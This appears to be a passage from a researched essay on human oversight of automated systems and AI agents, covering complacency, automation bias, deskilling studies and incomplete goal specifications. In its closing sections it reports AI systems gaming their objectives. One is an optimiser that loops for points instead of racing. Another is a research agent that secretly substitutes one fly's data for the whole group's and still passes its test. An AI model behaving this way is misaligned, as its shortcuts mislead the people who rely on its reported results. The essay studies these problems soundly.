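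*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report from the same group, describes the method in detail. The study had 24 participants. In every ten-minute block, pointers went out of position 16 times across the four gauges. Usually the automation detected the fault, lit a red warning light and corrected it within four seconds. When the automation missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the fault and press a key.

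The automation caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for some participants and 9 in every block for others. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and 9 every ten minutes. The researchers expected that people whose system never varied would make up their minds about it early and stop questioning it.

In the first block, people whose automation varied and people whose automation was constant did not differ significantly in how many of its failures they caught. In all 11 later blocks, the group with varying automation caught more. Its detection rate passed 80 per cent after the fourth block, while the constant group's rate stayed low. When the automation stopped working altogether during the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but never caught up.

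Surprisingly, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people whose system caught 9 faults and missed seven in ten minutes did not notice a significantly larger share of the misses than people whose system caught 14 and missed two. Attention may therefore lapse even when a machine works poorly, as long as its reliability doesn't change. But both systems were far less reliable than an autopilot, so we can't tell from this result what happens when failures come once a year.

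In the 1993 paper, participants detected failures very efficiently when monitoring the gauges was their only task, however reliable the automation was. They were clearly able to see the failures, so when they missed them while doing other tasks, they were presumably looking elsewhere. This distinguishes complacency from the vigilance decrement, which appears even in people who have nothing else to look at.

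### Losing the picture

Someone who does notice a failure still has to understand it. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied pilots and air traffic controllers, used the term "situation awareness" for perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris tested whether automation reduces situation awareness. Participants made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that uses stored rules to recommend decisions. In some conditions the system only advised them, in others it decided unless they objected, and under full automation it decided alone. The system then failed, and participants had to decide for themselves.

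People took longer to decide after the failure when their situation awareness had been low, and it was lowest under full automation. People using full automation had generally perceived the facts as well as those working by hand, but understood them less well. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the main cause was the shift from actively working on a problem to passively receiving its solution. If so, making people look at the screen will not be enough. The office worker could read every file name on the list and still not realise that the agent had moved from one client's drafts to another client's contracts.

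Wickens and Kessel had earlier found, as Strauch reports in his article on Bainbridge, that people detected faults in a system better when they were controlling it by hand than when they were monitoring an automatic controller. A person who is steering constantly makes small corrections, so she can notice a fault when the system doesn't respond as she expected. Someone who only watches doesn't get this feedback.

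It is harder to observe what people think about while the machine works. For *Thoughts in Flight* (Casner and Schooler, 2014), eighteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator while an experimenter occasionally interrupted to ask what they were thinking about. Thoughts about the immediate task made up 50 per cent of the total at the lower of two levels of automation and 27 per cent at the higher. Thoughts about the wider flight, such as planning ahead, rose from 29 to 56 per cent, as Whitehead would have hoped.

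But the pilots didn't use all the freed attention for flying. When the flight was going to plan, 21 per cent of their thoughts were unrelated to it, compared with 7 per cent when they were having difficulties. The figure reached 25 per cent when they were not interacting with the automation. These are self-reports from a small group, and being interrupted may have brought the pilots' minds back to the flight. The low figure during difficulties is encouraging because it suggests that pilots refocus once they know something is wrong. But it doesn't show that they would have noticed a problem without something alerting them to it, and catching such problems is why someone has to monitor the flight.

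### Taking the machine's word for it

Automation bias can mislead someone even when she is looking in the right place. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave students a simulated flight task in which some had a computer aid that announced events needing a response. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the students could check it against gauges they knew were always correct. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid responded only about three-fifths of the time, while students without one responded to nearly all the same events. Students also often followed the aid's recommendations when the gauges showed they were wrong.

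Trained professionals make the same kind of mistake with AI advice. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced, and the researchers had made 12 of these ratings wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggested rating was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. Experience seems to have given some protection, though the most experienced group contained only five people.

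The radiologists may have looked at the images, felt unsure and given the suggestion too much weight, so these results don't show that they had stopped looking. Deferring to an adviser who is usually right can also be sensible, even though it will sometimes produce a wrong answer. The students' errors are harder to excuse, because they had gauges they knew to be more reliable than the aid.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the same tendencies affect people who supervise AI agents. They cite research in which experienced software developers trusted an agent's plan to match what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also note that people agree with an AI system more readily when they see its decision before forming their own. Someone supervising an agent nearly always sees its proposal first, and a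 long run of permission requests can also cause approval fatigue, the habit of granting requests unread. Mitchell and colleagues base their argument on other people's findings, many of them about chatbots or older automation, so it is uncertain how strong these effects are with agents.

### When it pays to look away

So far, looking away has appeared as a failing. But attention spent on a machine is unavailable for anything else, and a person who checked everything would gain little by delegating. Whether a check is worth making depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the machine has made a serious mistake, *d* the chance that a check would catch it, *L* the loss that catching it would avert, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking pays only if

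*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the office worker needs one minute to check a night's deletions, so *c* is 1. A lost contract would take 1,000 minutes to replace, so *L* is 1,000, and she would spot the deletion nine times in ten, so *d* is 0.9. If the agent deletes a contract one night in a hundred, the left side is 0.01 × 0.9 × 1,000, or 9. Each minute of checking saves nine on average, so she should check. If the agent deletes a contract one night in ten thousand, the left side is 0.09. A minute of checking would then save about five seconds on average, so she would do better not to check. Checking breaks even when the agent deletes a contract one night in 900.

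On this reasoning, the better a machine works, the less anyone should watch it. Watching a nearly perfect machine as closely as a poor one would waste time. Someone who watched it less and missed a few mistakes would not necessarily have been careless, because even a sensible policy of not checking will occasionally let a harmful mistake through.

But the calculation depends on knowing *p*, and the rate of a rare failure takes a long time to establish. If the agent has worked for 100 nights without a mistake, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 per cent, which would make the left side of the inequality 27. (A standard approximation puts the upper limit, with 95 per cent confidence, at three divided by the number of trials.) She would need about 2,700 faultless nights, or more than seven years, to be equally confident that the rate was below one in 900. Somebody would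 also have to check the work to confirm that those nights were faultless. In practice she might reasonably rely on other evidence, such as tests by the agent's developer, because her own run of faultless nights would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

The National Academies chapter reports that people detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer, so *d* falls along with *p*. Suppose the agent fails one night in 500. With *d* at 0.9, the left side is 1.8 and checking is worthwhile. If months of correct lists have reduced *d* to 0.4, the left side falls to 0.8 and checking is no longer worthwhile. She now has a good reason not to check, but only because she has become bad at it. A manager who assumes that she still catches nine mistakes in ten will think the folder is much safer than it is.

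This decline may be partly reversible. The same chapter describes several experiments in which people who first trained with frequent signals went on to detect more, even after signals became rare. Planting a few contracts on the agent's list might therefore keep *d* higher, although someone would have to make sure the agent didn't delete them. Endsley and Kiris's results suggest that checking also helps a person maintain the understanding she will need when something goes wrong, a benefit the inequality leaves out.

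The calculation also depends on whose loss *L* is. Suppose the agent fails one night in a hundred, but 950 of the 1,000 minutes of repair work fall to a colleague. The check is still worth nine minutes to the office as a whole, but only 0.45 of a minute to the office worker, so she won't make it if she considers only her own time. She may be rational and still impose a risk on people who never agreed to it. The pedestrian killed by a self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had no say in how closely its operator watched the road.

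### Was anyone actually complacent?

If looking away can be rational, missed failures don't prove complacency. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made this objection in *Attention and Complacency* (2000), writing that calling behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations). The fault may lie in the system's design. A person with several displays can look at only one at a time, so even someone who divides her attention as well as possible will miss events on the others. Moray and Inagaki held that researchers could call her complacent only if they showed that she looked at a display less often than she should have.

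The gauge experiments are open to this objection. In the 1992 study, Parasuraman and colleagues told participants to concentrate on steering and fuel because the gauges were automated. Participants were also told to watch for failures, but not how to weigh a missed failure against less accurate steering. Those who neglected the gauges might have been following instructions.

Other details make it less likely that people were sensibly saving effort. People whose automation varied in reliability caught more failures than people whose automation was constantly poor, even though the varying system failed less often on average. If everyone had been judging whether checking was worth the effort, the people with constantly poor automation should have checked at least as much. Parasuraman and colleagues also found no significant differences in steering, so catching more failures doesn't seem to have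 made steering worse. With only 24 participants, the study could easily have missed a small effect, but people whose automation had constant reliability don't appear to have gained much by looking away.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* addresses the objection with a model that assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation of this kind and finds the one with the lowest penalty. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. This is compatible with the inequality above, because if a glance at the gauges carries a small enough penalty, it is worthwhile whether the automation misses two faults or seven. Applied to earlier data, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored in a way that carried a higher penalty. But their monitoring also became more efficient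 over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient. The evidence therefore suggests that they monitored imperfectly, but it doesn't show that their trust in the machine made them careless.

To tell whether people are checking a machine too little or sensibly saving effort, researchers would need to record where they look, since a person can look at the display and still miss a failure. They would also need to tell participants how much each miss and each lapse in the other tasks will count against them, which would define a best strategy to compare their behaviour with. Then they could change the failure rate, the stakes or the effort of checking, one at a time. Someone who is sensibly saving effort should look more often when failures become more likely or more serious, and less often again when the danger has passed. Someone whose attention has lapsed may not respond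 at all. Mackworth's participants detected no more skips when he had told them to expect more, which looks like a lapse, but without a record of their eye movements nobody can tell whether they looked harder and still missed the skips.

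## Do people keep the skill they need to step in?

Suppose the office worker does spot the signed contract on the agent's list and presses the stop button. By then the agent has moved 900 files, and she has to finish the job by hand. She needs to know which clients' drafts are safe to remove and where the contracts belong.

She may have known this once and forgotten it because the agent has done the sorting for years, which is called deskilling, the loss of a skill through disuse. She may have joined the office after the agent arrived and never learned it. Or she may still be able to sort files well but not bother while the agent is there to do it.

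Researchers often use "deskilling" for losing a skill, never acquiring it, and leaving it idle, but each needs different evidence. Researchers can show that people lost a skill only if they know how well those people performed before. To show that people never acquired it, they need a comparison with people who learned without the machine. If a skill is only idle, performance should recover soon after the machine is gone.

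### What pilots forget

In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations. Airline pilots who use automation, however, never stop flying. They are supposed to follow what the automation does, which might be enough practice to keep these skills.

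Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, mostly in highly automated aircraft. They flew with the autopilot, by hand with a display that showed them how to steer, and by hand using only the basic instruments. Most flew well on basic instruments alone, although only two said they ever practised it. While approaching the airport area, the pilots strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude on 10 per cent of occasions by hand and 2 per cent with the autopilot, a difference that was not statistically significant.

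The pilots did much worse without the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and works out the next step of the route. They had to navigate by radio beacons and charts, a skill they had all learned but no longer practised. Fifteen of the 16 made at least one significant error. Nearly all of them could operate the beacon equipment, but they forgot to consult the chart and work out what should happen next. Three descended below the minimum safe altitude published for the landing.

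The researchers also introduced instrument faults, after secretly disabling the system that normally announces them. Nearly every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but many did not find out what. When one altimeter lagged, five pilots failed to compare it with the others, and all five left their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and eight did so at least four times.

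These results match the pattern from 1971, but they don't prove that the pilots had lost any skill, because Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for them and no comparison group. Pilots who had recently practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better than the rest, which disuse doesn't easily explain, although their practice may have covered only a few familiar faults. Pilots whose minds wandered from the flight more often also made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation. This correlation gives some support to the idea that keeping track of what the automation is doing preserves skill, but a pilot who is inattentive by temperament might both daydream and make errors, however automation had affected his skill.

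### Lost or only idle?

A study of colonoscopy did have earlier scores. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for marking suspicious growths on the screen. The tool was on for some days and off for others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

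The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 before the tool arrived and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Factors other than the AI may have contributed. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme at the start of 2022, and the centres then took more patients from their waiting lists. They performed almost twice as many of the examinations under study in the second period as in the first. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex but had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

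Even with the AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations, fewer than they had found unaided before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because those trials compared AI-assisted doctors with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined. But busier clinics or different patients could also explain the result, if they lowered detection across the board. The difference between the AI-assisted examinations and the earlier unaided ones was not significant after adjustment, so it can't show which explanation is right.

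If the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may still have kept their skill. They had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and the skills of such people are unlikely to change much in a few months, according to Budzyń and colleagues. The researchers use this argument to rule out a general drift over time, but it counts equally against real skill loss. More likely, the doctors had grown used to the marks on the screen and searched less thoroughly without them. Budzyń and colleagues suspect a loss of motivation and focus. They cite one experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when AI was on, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected computer support.

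Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 per cent of examinations before the AI period, 26.7 per cent during it and 27.2 per cent after it. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. Neither group's rate after the AI period differed significantly from its rate before.

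The Norwegian study found no significant change, and its results are precise enough to limit how large a lasting loss could be. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma after the AI arrived were 0.69 times what they had been. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the corresponding figure was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. A lasting loss as large as the Polish fall therefore looks unlikely, although the two studies measured slightly different things. The result for the less experienced doctors is harder to interpret because they gained more than a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could hide a loss, and three of them contributed 25 examinations or fewer to the last phase.

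Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may have been temporary, appearing while doctors were using AI in their other examinations and fading after they stopped. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) counts somewhat against this. It studied a centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms, so examinations with and without AI took place during the same period, as they had in Poland. Over three years and 4,712 matched examinations, detection without AI did not decline. However, the study was not randomised, and an accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, notes that developers of the AI system were on the research team.

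*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Budzyń and colleagues have since written, in a reply to letters about their paper, that they designed the study to generate hypotheses, not definitive conclusions.

In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's flight task, students with a computer aid missed many events that students without it caught easily, which is clearer evidence that people leave a skill unused.

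Kosmyna and colleagues make a stronger claim in the widely discussed *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), that the effects persist after the help is gone. They recorded the electrical brain activity of 54 people writing essays with or without ChatGPT. According to the summary in *PAUSE* (2026), ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. Some effects lingered when they later wrote without help, which Kosmyna and colleagues called "cognitive debt".

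The evidence for lingering effects comes from a final session with only 18 participants, according to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026). In a comment on the experiment, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue for a more conservative interpretation. Brain connectivity is also an indirect measure of skill. People probably do less mental work when a machine does part of a task, and a brain recording can't show how well they would write alone. The findings on recall and ownership are easier to interpret. They fit what Berberian and colleagues found in their flight simulator, where people felt less like the cause of a manoeuvre as the system did more of it.

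### Never learning it

There is stronger experimental evidence that people who get help may fail to learn. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without an AI assistant. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. The assistant could write correct code for both tasks. The participants then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

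The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the other group 67 per cent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. This fairly large difference, 0.74 standard deviations, was widest on questions about finding faults in code. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. Shen and Tamkin watched every screen recording and sorted the AI users into six patterns. Those who handed over all the coding finished fastest, in about 20 minutes, but scored 39 per cent, while those who had the assistant write code and then worked to understand it scored 86 per cent. However, participants chose how to use the assistant, so the high scorers may have been more curious or more capable to begin with. The groups were also small, with only 26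 people divided among the six patterns.

Participants were also asked to work as fast as they could, which discourages anyone with an assistant from stopping to learn. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it couldn't show whether the AI users would have caught up after a month of using Trio at work.

Other studies have found no harm. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who had learned with an AI code generator did about as well without it as those who had learned unaided. A week later they did slightly better, though not significantly. Their training included modifying code by hand, which may have helped them keep their skill. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), doctors who had trained with AI later performed better on quality measures than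 those who had trained without it. That study used past records from only six doctors, so differences between them could easily explain the result.

Larger studies suggest that the effect depends on the learner. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. It searched their practice records for a pattern it associates with AI use. The more strongly users showed this pattern, the more slowly they improved, except among those who had qualified for elite contests. The study suggests that the elite programmers used AI to add to their practice, while others used it to avoid practising. The records alone can't establish this, because people who were already losing interest may have turned to AI as a result.

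### Doing a task and judging it

Someone who supervises a machine may not need to be able to do its work, as long as she can tell whether it has done the work well. People can judge many things they can't do. For example, a diner who can't cook can tell when the soup is too salty.

In these examples the fault is visible in the result. Other faults stay hidden until much later. For example, a program may work for one user but fail when two use it together, or a contract may be missing from a folder that looks tidy. To find these faults, a person has to know where this kind of work tends to go wrong. People often learn this by making mistakes and fixing them, which Shen and Tamkin think is why their unaided group learned more.

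Their experiment is directly relevant here because the quiz mostly tested judgement. People had to find faults, explain what code did and answer questions about concepts, but they didn't have to write code. On average, people who had done less of the work themselves were worse at judging it. Yet the AI users who worked to understand the assistant's code scored higher than the average for people who had written their own. If a larger experiment confirmed this, it would suggest that people can learn to judge work they haven't done, provided they study it closely.

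Even that would not show that a complete beginner could do so. More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, so they could draw on their experience of writing other code. A better test would assign beginners to write programs, to study and correct programs written by others, or to have an AI write them. After the same amount of time, everyone would look for planted faults in unfamiliar code. If those who had only studied and corrected programs found as many faults as those who had written them, it would show that people can learn to judge code without writing it.

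Skill at judging can also fade while a person keeps doing the rest of the job. The Polish doctors still steered the camera and removed the growths themselves. If the AI harmed anything, it was their ability or willingness to notice growths on the screen, which practice at handling the camera would not have protected.

Judging also involves several skills. The pilots in the simulator were good at noticing that an instrument was wrong, but many didn't work out which instrument it was or what to do about it. Noticing is enough for a supervisor who can stop the machine, but a pilot also has to find the fault and keep flying.

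Mitchell and colleagues argue that extended use of AI weakens the abilities people need to oversee AI agents. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". Experiments only partly support this claim. There is good evidence that people can learn less when a machine does the work, but much weaker evidence that experienced people lose their judgement. An experienced person can also be a learner, though. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an experienced developer who uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar programming language. She may not realise how much of her judgement doesn't apply to the new language.

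### When does a lost skill matter?

Many people have become worse at mental arithmetic since calculators became common, and few regard this as a disaster. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe a similar shift in medicine as "skill reallocation", in which people practise a task less once a tool does it reliably and attend to something else. A doctor using AI might spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing parts of the bowel that are hard to see. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is missing or misleading.

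AI agents are only partly comparable to calculators. A calculator gives the right answer to whatever sum people enter, so they rarely have to take over from it. Their own typing is the main source of error, and a rough estimate of the answer will catch most serious mistakes. They can therefore lose much of their skill at doing arithmetic as long as they can still tell whether an answer is plausible. An AI agent can make mistakes that its user did nothing to cause, and in work like clearing the folder, a rough sense of the right answer will not reveal them.

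A loss can also be worth accepting even when the skill still matters. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. Suppose that this is the gain whenever the AI is on, and that the 6-point Polish fall is the cost whenever it is off. If *u* is the share of examinations with AI, the average change in detection is

8.1 × *u* − 6.0 × (1 − *u*).

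This is positive when *u* is more than about 43 per cent. On these figures, a hospital that used AI in nearly every examination would find more adenomas, even though its doctors had become worse at finding them without it. But at the Polish centres, detection was lower than before both with the AI and without it, so no value of *u* would have produced a gain. Whether the loss is worth accepting therefore depends on how much of that fall the AI caused, which the study cannot establish.

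The answer also depends on how long the effects last, and there is little evidence on this. Shen and Tamkin tested people within the hour, the study of beginners within a week or so, and the Polish study within a few months. The three-year colonoscopy study is longer, but it excluded novices. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) partly explains why evidence is scarce. With two exceptions, the studies it surveys either have millions of records of AI use but no measure of learning, or measure learning in about a thousand people at most. There are hints of lasting harm. *PAUSE* describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem it could solve, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered.

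None of these studies followed the later generations Bainbridge worried about, people who learn a job with AI from the start and then do it for years. Most of the pilots and doctors in these studies learned their work before automation took over part of it, as the former manual operators of her day did. The results may therefore make the next generation look safer than it is.

How much a lost skill matters also depends on how quickly someone can recover it. The office worker could probably relearn the folder in an afternoon if a colleague remembered how it used to work, but she would have nobody to ask if everyone in the office joined after it started using the agent. A pilot with a false airspeed reading doesn't have time to relearn a skill.

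## How does a machine's action come apart from what the person meant?

Better attention and fresher skills would help the office worker catch the agent's mistakes, but a lack of them doesn't explain why a signed contract was on its list. The agent was working correctly, but her instruction didn't exclude the contract, so the problem existed before the agent did anything she could watch.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) gave an early warning that although people might eventually understand anything a learning machine did, they might do so only after it had finished, too late for the knowledge to be useful. He was disputing the popular belief that machines produce only what people have put into them, so people can always step in and change what they do. His counterexample was a checkers program that adjusted its strategy using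 records of earlier games. After 10 to 20 hours of training, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

Wiener didn't think an off switch would solve this. Someone with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles but be unable to stand because he can't sense the position of his body. Similarly, a person can be able to stop a machine but not know when to do it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory doesn't have to do anything in a split second, and it is too fast for its owner only because he finds out about its effects so slowly.

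Wiener concluded that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". Someone who can watch and interrupt the machine can start with a rough instruction and correct the result as it takes shape. If she can't intervene, the result depends on how well she expressed her purpose at the start.

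### Why instructions have gaps

A machine receives a specification, which may be an instruction, a rule or a measure to improve. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that specifications fall short of intent for much the same reasons that contracts do. Economists and legal scholars have recognised for decades that people can hardly ever write a contract that settles what each party will receive whatever happens. An agreement to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday looks complete, but neither party means it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

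Some gaps in an instruction exist because nobody thought of the circumstance, as the office worker didn't think of the contracts. Others exist because thinking and drafting take effort. Some limits, such as "keep whatever we might need", are hard to put in terms that anyone can check. People sometimes leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. The office worker might plan to improve the instruction after seeing what the agent does on the first night.

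Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in specifying a machine's goal are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". If they are right, Wiener's advice is very hard to follow. A programmer can completely specify some tasks, such as putting a list of numbers in order, but nobody can be sure they have stated their whole purpose for a task as loosely defined as tidying a shared folder.

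Contracts work fairly well despite their gaps because law and custom add terms that nobody wrote down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield show why this matters for machines with an example from earlier research on AI safety, in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Later, someone puts a vase in its path. If the robot's reward depends only on boxes moved, it will knock the vase over. A person hired on the same terms, paid for each box with no mention of vases, would walk round it. She knows that she might have to pay for the vase, lose her job or get a bad reputation, and she would probably feel ashamed. Her employer would be relying on law and custom to protect the vase.

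A designer can't solve the problem by adding the missing norms one at a time, because what the norms require depends on the situation. Nobody cares about a broken vase if the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients, but those patients may care a great deal if the vase is sacred to them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjecture that any robust solution will need machines that can consult norms outside their instructions, as the human mover does.

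They were writing in 2018, mainly about systems that learned from a numerical reward and little else. A modern language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing and will answer yes if asked whether offices keep signed contracts, so it is now less plausible that the machine lacks the norm. It may still fail to apply the norm while working through a folder, or it may lack the local facts that the norm depends on. The human mover also has a job and a reputation to lose, which gives her a reason to stop and think.

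Economists call the wider difficulty a principal–agent problem, in which one person delegates authority to another, whose actions may not serve the first person's interests. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) applies the same description to AI systems with incomplete objectives. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the problem arises even though a machine, unlike a human employee with interests of her own, might seem to have only the goal its designer gives it. The machine's goal is the one the designer stated, and wherever that differs from the one the designer intended, the machine can do better on the stated goal by doing worse on the intended one.

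### What an optimiser does with a gap

An optimiser is a system that looks for whatever scores highest on a given measure. OpenAI trained one to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points, expecting this to teach it to race. It learned to score highly by circling through the same targets without finishing the race. A person told to play the game would have understood that she was supposed to race, but the optimiser was trained only to raise its score.

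Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, use a mathematical model to work out when this does harm. A small example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose a manager cares about how quickly her team answers customers and how accurate the answers are. She has 100 hours of staff time, of which *a* go to speed and *b* to accuracy, so *a* + *b* = 100. The value to her is

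10√*a* + 10√*b*.

Because of the square roots, each extra hour on either goal adds less than the one before. She starts with 36 hours on speed and 64 on accuracy, and tells a machine only to raise *a*.

| Hours on speed (*a*) | Hours on accuracy (*b*) | Value to the manager |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 64 | 140 |
| 50 | 50 | 141.4 |
| 64 | 36 | 140 |
| 80 | 20 | 134.2 |
| 99 | 1 | 109.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 |

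Each row is better than the one above by the machine's measure. The first 14 hours moved help the manager slightly, because speed had been getting too little time. She is no worse off than at the start until *a* passes 64. After that her losses accelerate, and she loses 9.5 from the last hour alone. A week's trial in which the machine moved only a few hours would give her good evidence that it was helping, but would badly mislead her about what it would do if she left it running.

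Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the measure it optimises includes only the first two. As the system optimises this measure, the total value of all four rises, levels off and then falls. The same happens whichever two the designers choose.

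They also prove, more generally, that if the machine settles on a final state, everything the person cares about but didn't mention will be at its lowest possible level. This is because the machine can exchange some *b* for more *a* as long as any *b* remains. The damage depends on how low the unmentioned things can go. The manager can't spend less than zero hours on accuracy, so her value never falls below 100. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person's total value can fall below any given level if an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough and if pushing the world far in any direction eventually leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

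The result also assumes that the things people value compete for limited resources and that the machine maximizes its measure. Many delegated tasks don't meet these assumptions. An agent told to clear the old files can stop when it judges that they are gone. If the office worker had asked it to free as much space as possible, the model would fit much better, since deleting any contract would free a little more space.

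One remedy is to stop the machine from changing anything the person hasn't mentioned. In the manager's case this would be safe but useless, because all 100 hours are in use and the machine can't raise *a* without lowering *b*. The remedy would help if some hours were idle. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to keep a machine from affecting a large and unknown set of things.

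Another remedy is to keep revising the instruction. At the start, one more hour is worth about 0.83 to the manager if it goes to speed and about 0.63 if it goes to accuracy, so she is right to ask for speed. When *a* reaches 50, the two are worth the same and she should stop the machine. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such revisions make the person steadily better off while these differences in value remain. Their proof assumes that the machine is efficient, meaning that it sacrifices unmentioned things only to gain mentioned ones, and that it changes the world slowly enough for people to react, as Wiener required. It also assumes that the person sees the whole state of the world at each step and knows what she values in it. The evidence on monitoring and situation awareness gives little reason to expect that of someone who has been watching a reliable machine for months.

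Economists have drawn a different lesson from the same difficulty, which is to reward measurable goals less. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by Holmström and Milgrom, whose example is paying teachers a fixed salary instead of tying their pay to test scores, so that they don't neglect creative problem-solving. A designer could similarly leave an easily measured goal out of a machine's reward if rewarding it would crowd out goals that nobody can measure. Researchers often call the general pattern Goodhart's law, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) connects it to the same economic work on measurable proxies.

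### From goal to plan to execution

Most people who use an AI agent state their goal in a sentence rather than giving it a number to maximise. This leaves room for the goal-plan-execution gap that Passi and Singh describe. The agent may misinterpret the goal when it makes the plan, or it may make a good plan and then lose track of information, mishandle an unusual case or take a shortcut.

One example comes from a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents do ordinary research tasks. The data came from videos of fruit flies exposed to a small light that went on and off, and the agent had to compare how fast the flies moved in each condition. The laboratory normally computes an average for each fly and then averages across the group. The agent returned a tidy file with numbers close enough to the correct ones to pass the test.

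When the researchers reviewed how the machine had got its results, they found that it had skipped analysing each fly. It had picked one fly with a lot of data and used it to represent all the others. By chance, this fly moved at close to the group's average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

A hypothetical example shows how much luck this took. Suppose five flies move at 4, 9, 10, 11 and 16 millimetres per second, an average of 10. An agent that used only the third fly would get exactly the right answer, while one that used only the first would get 4, and both outputs would look equally tidy.

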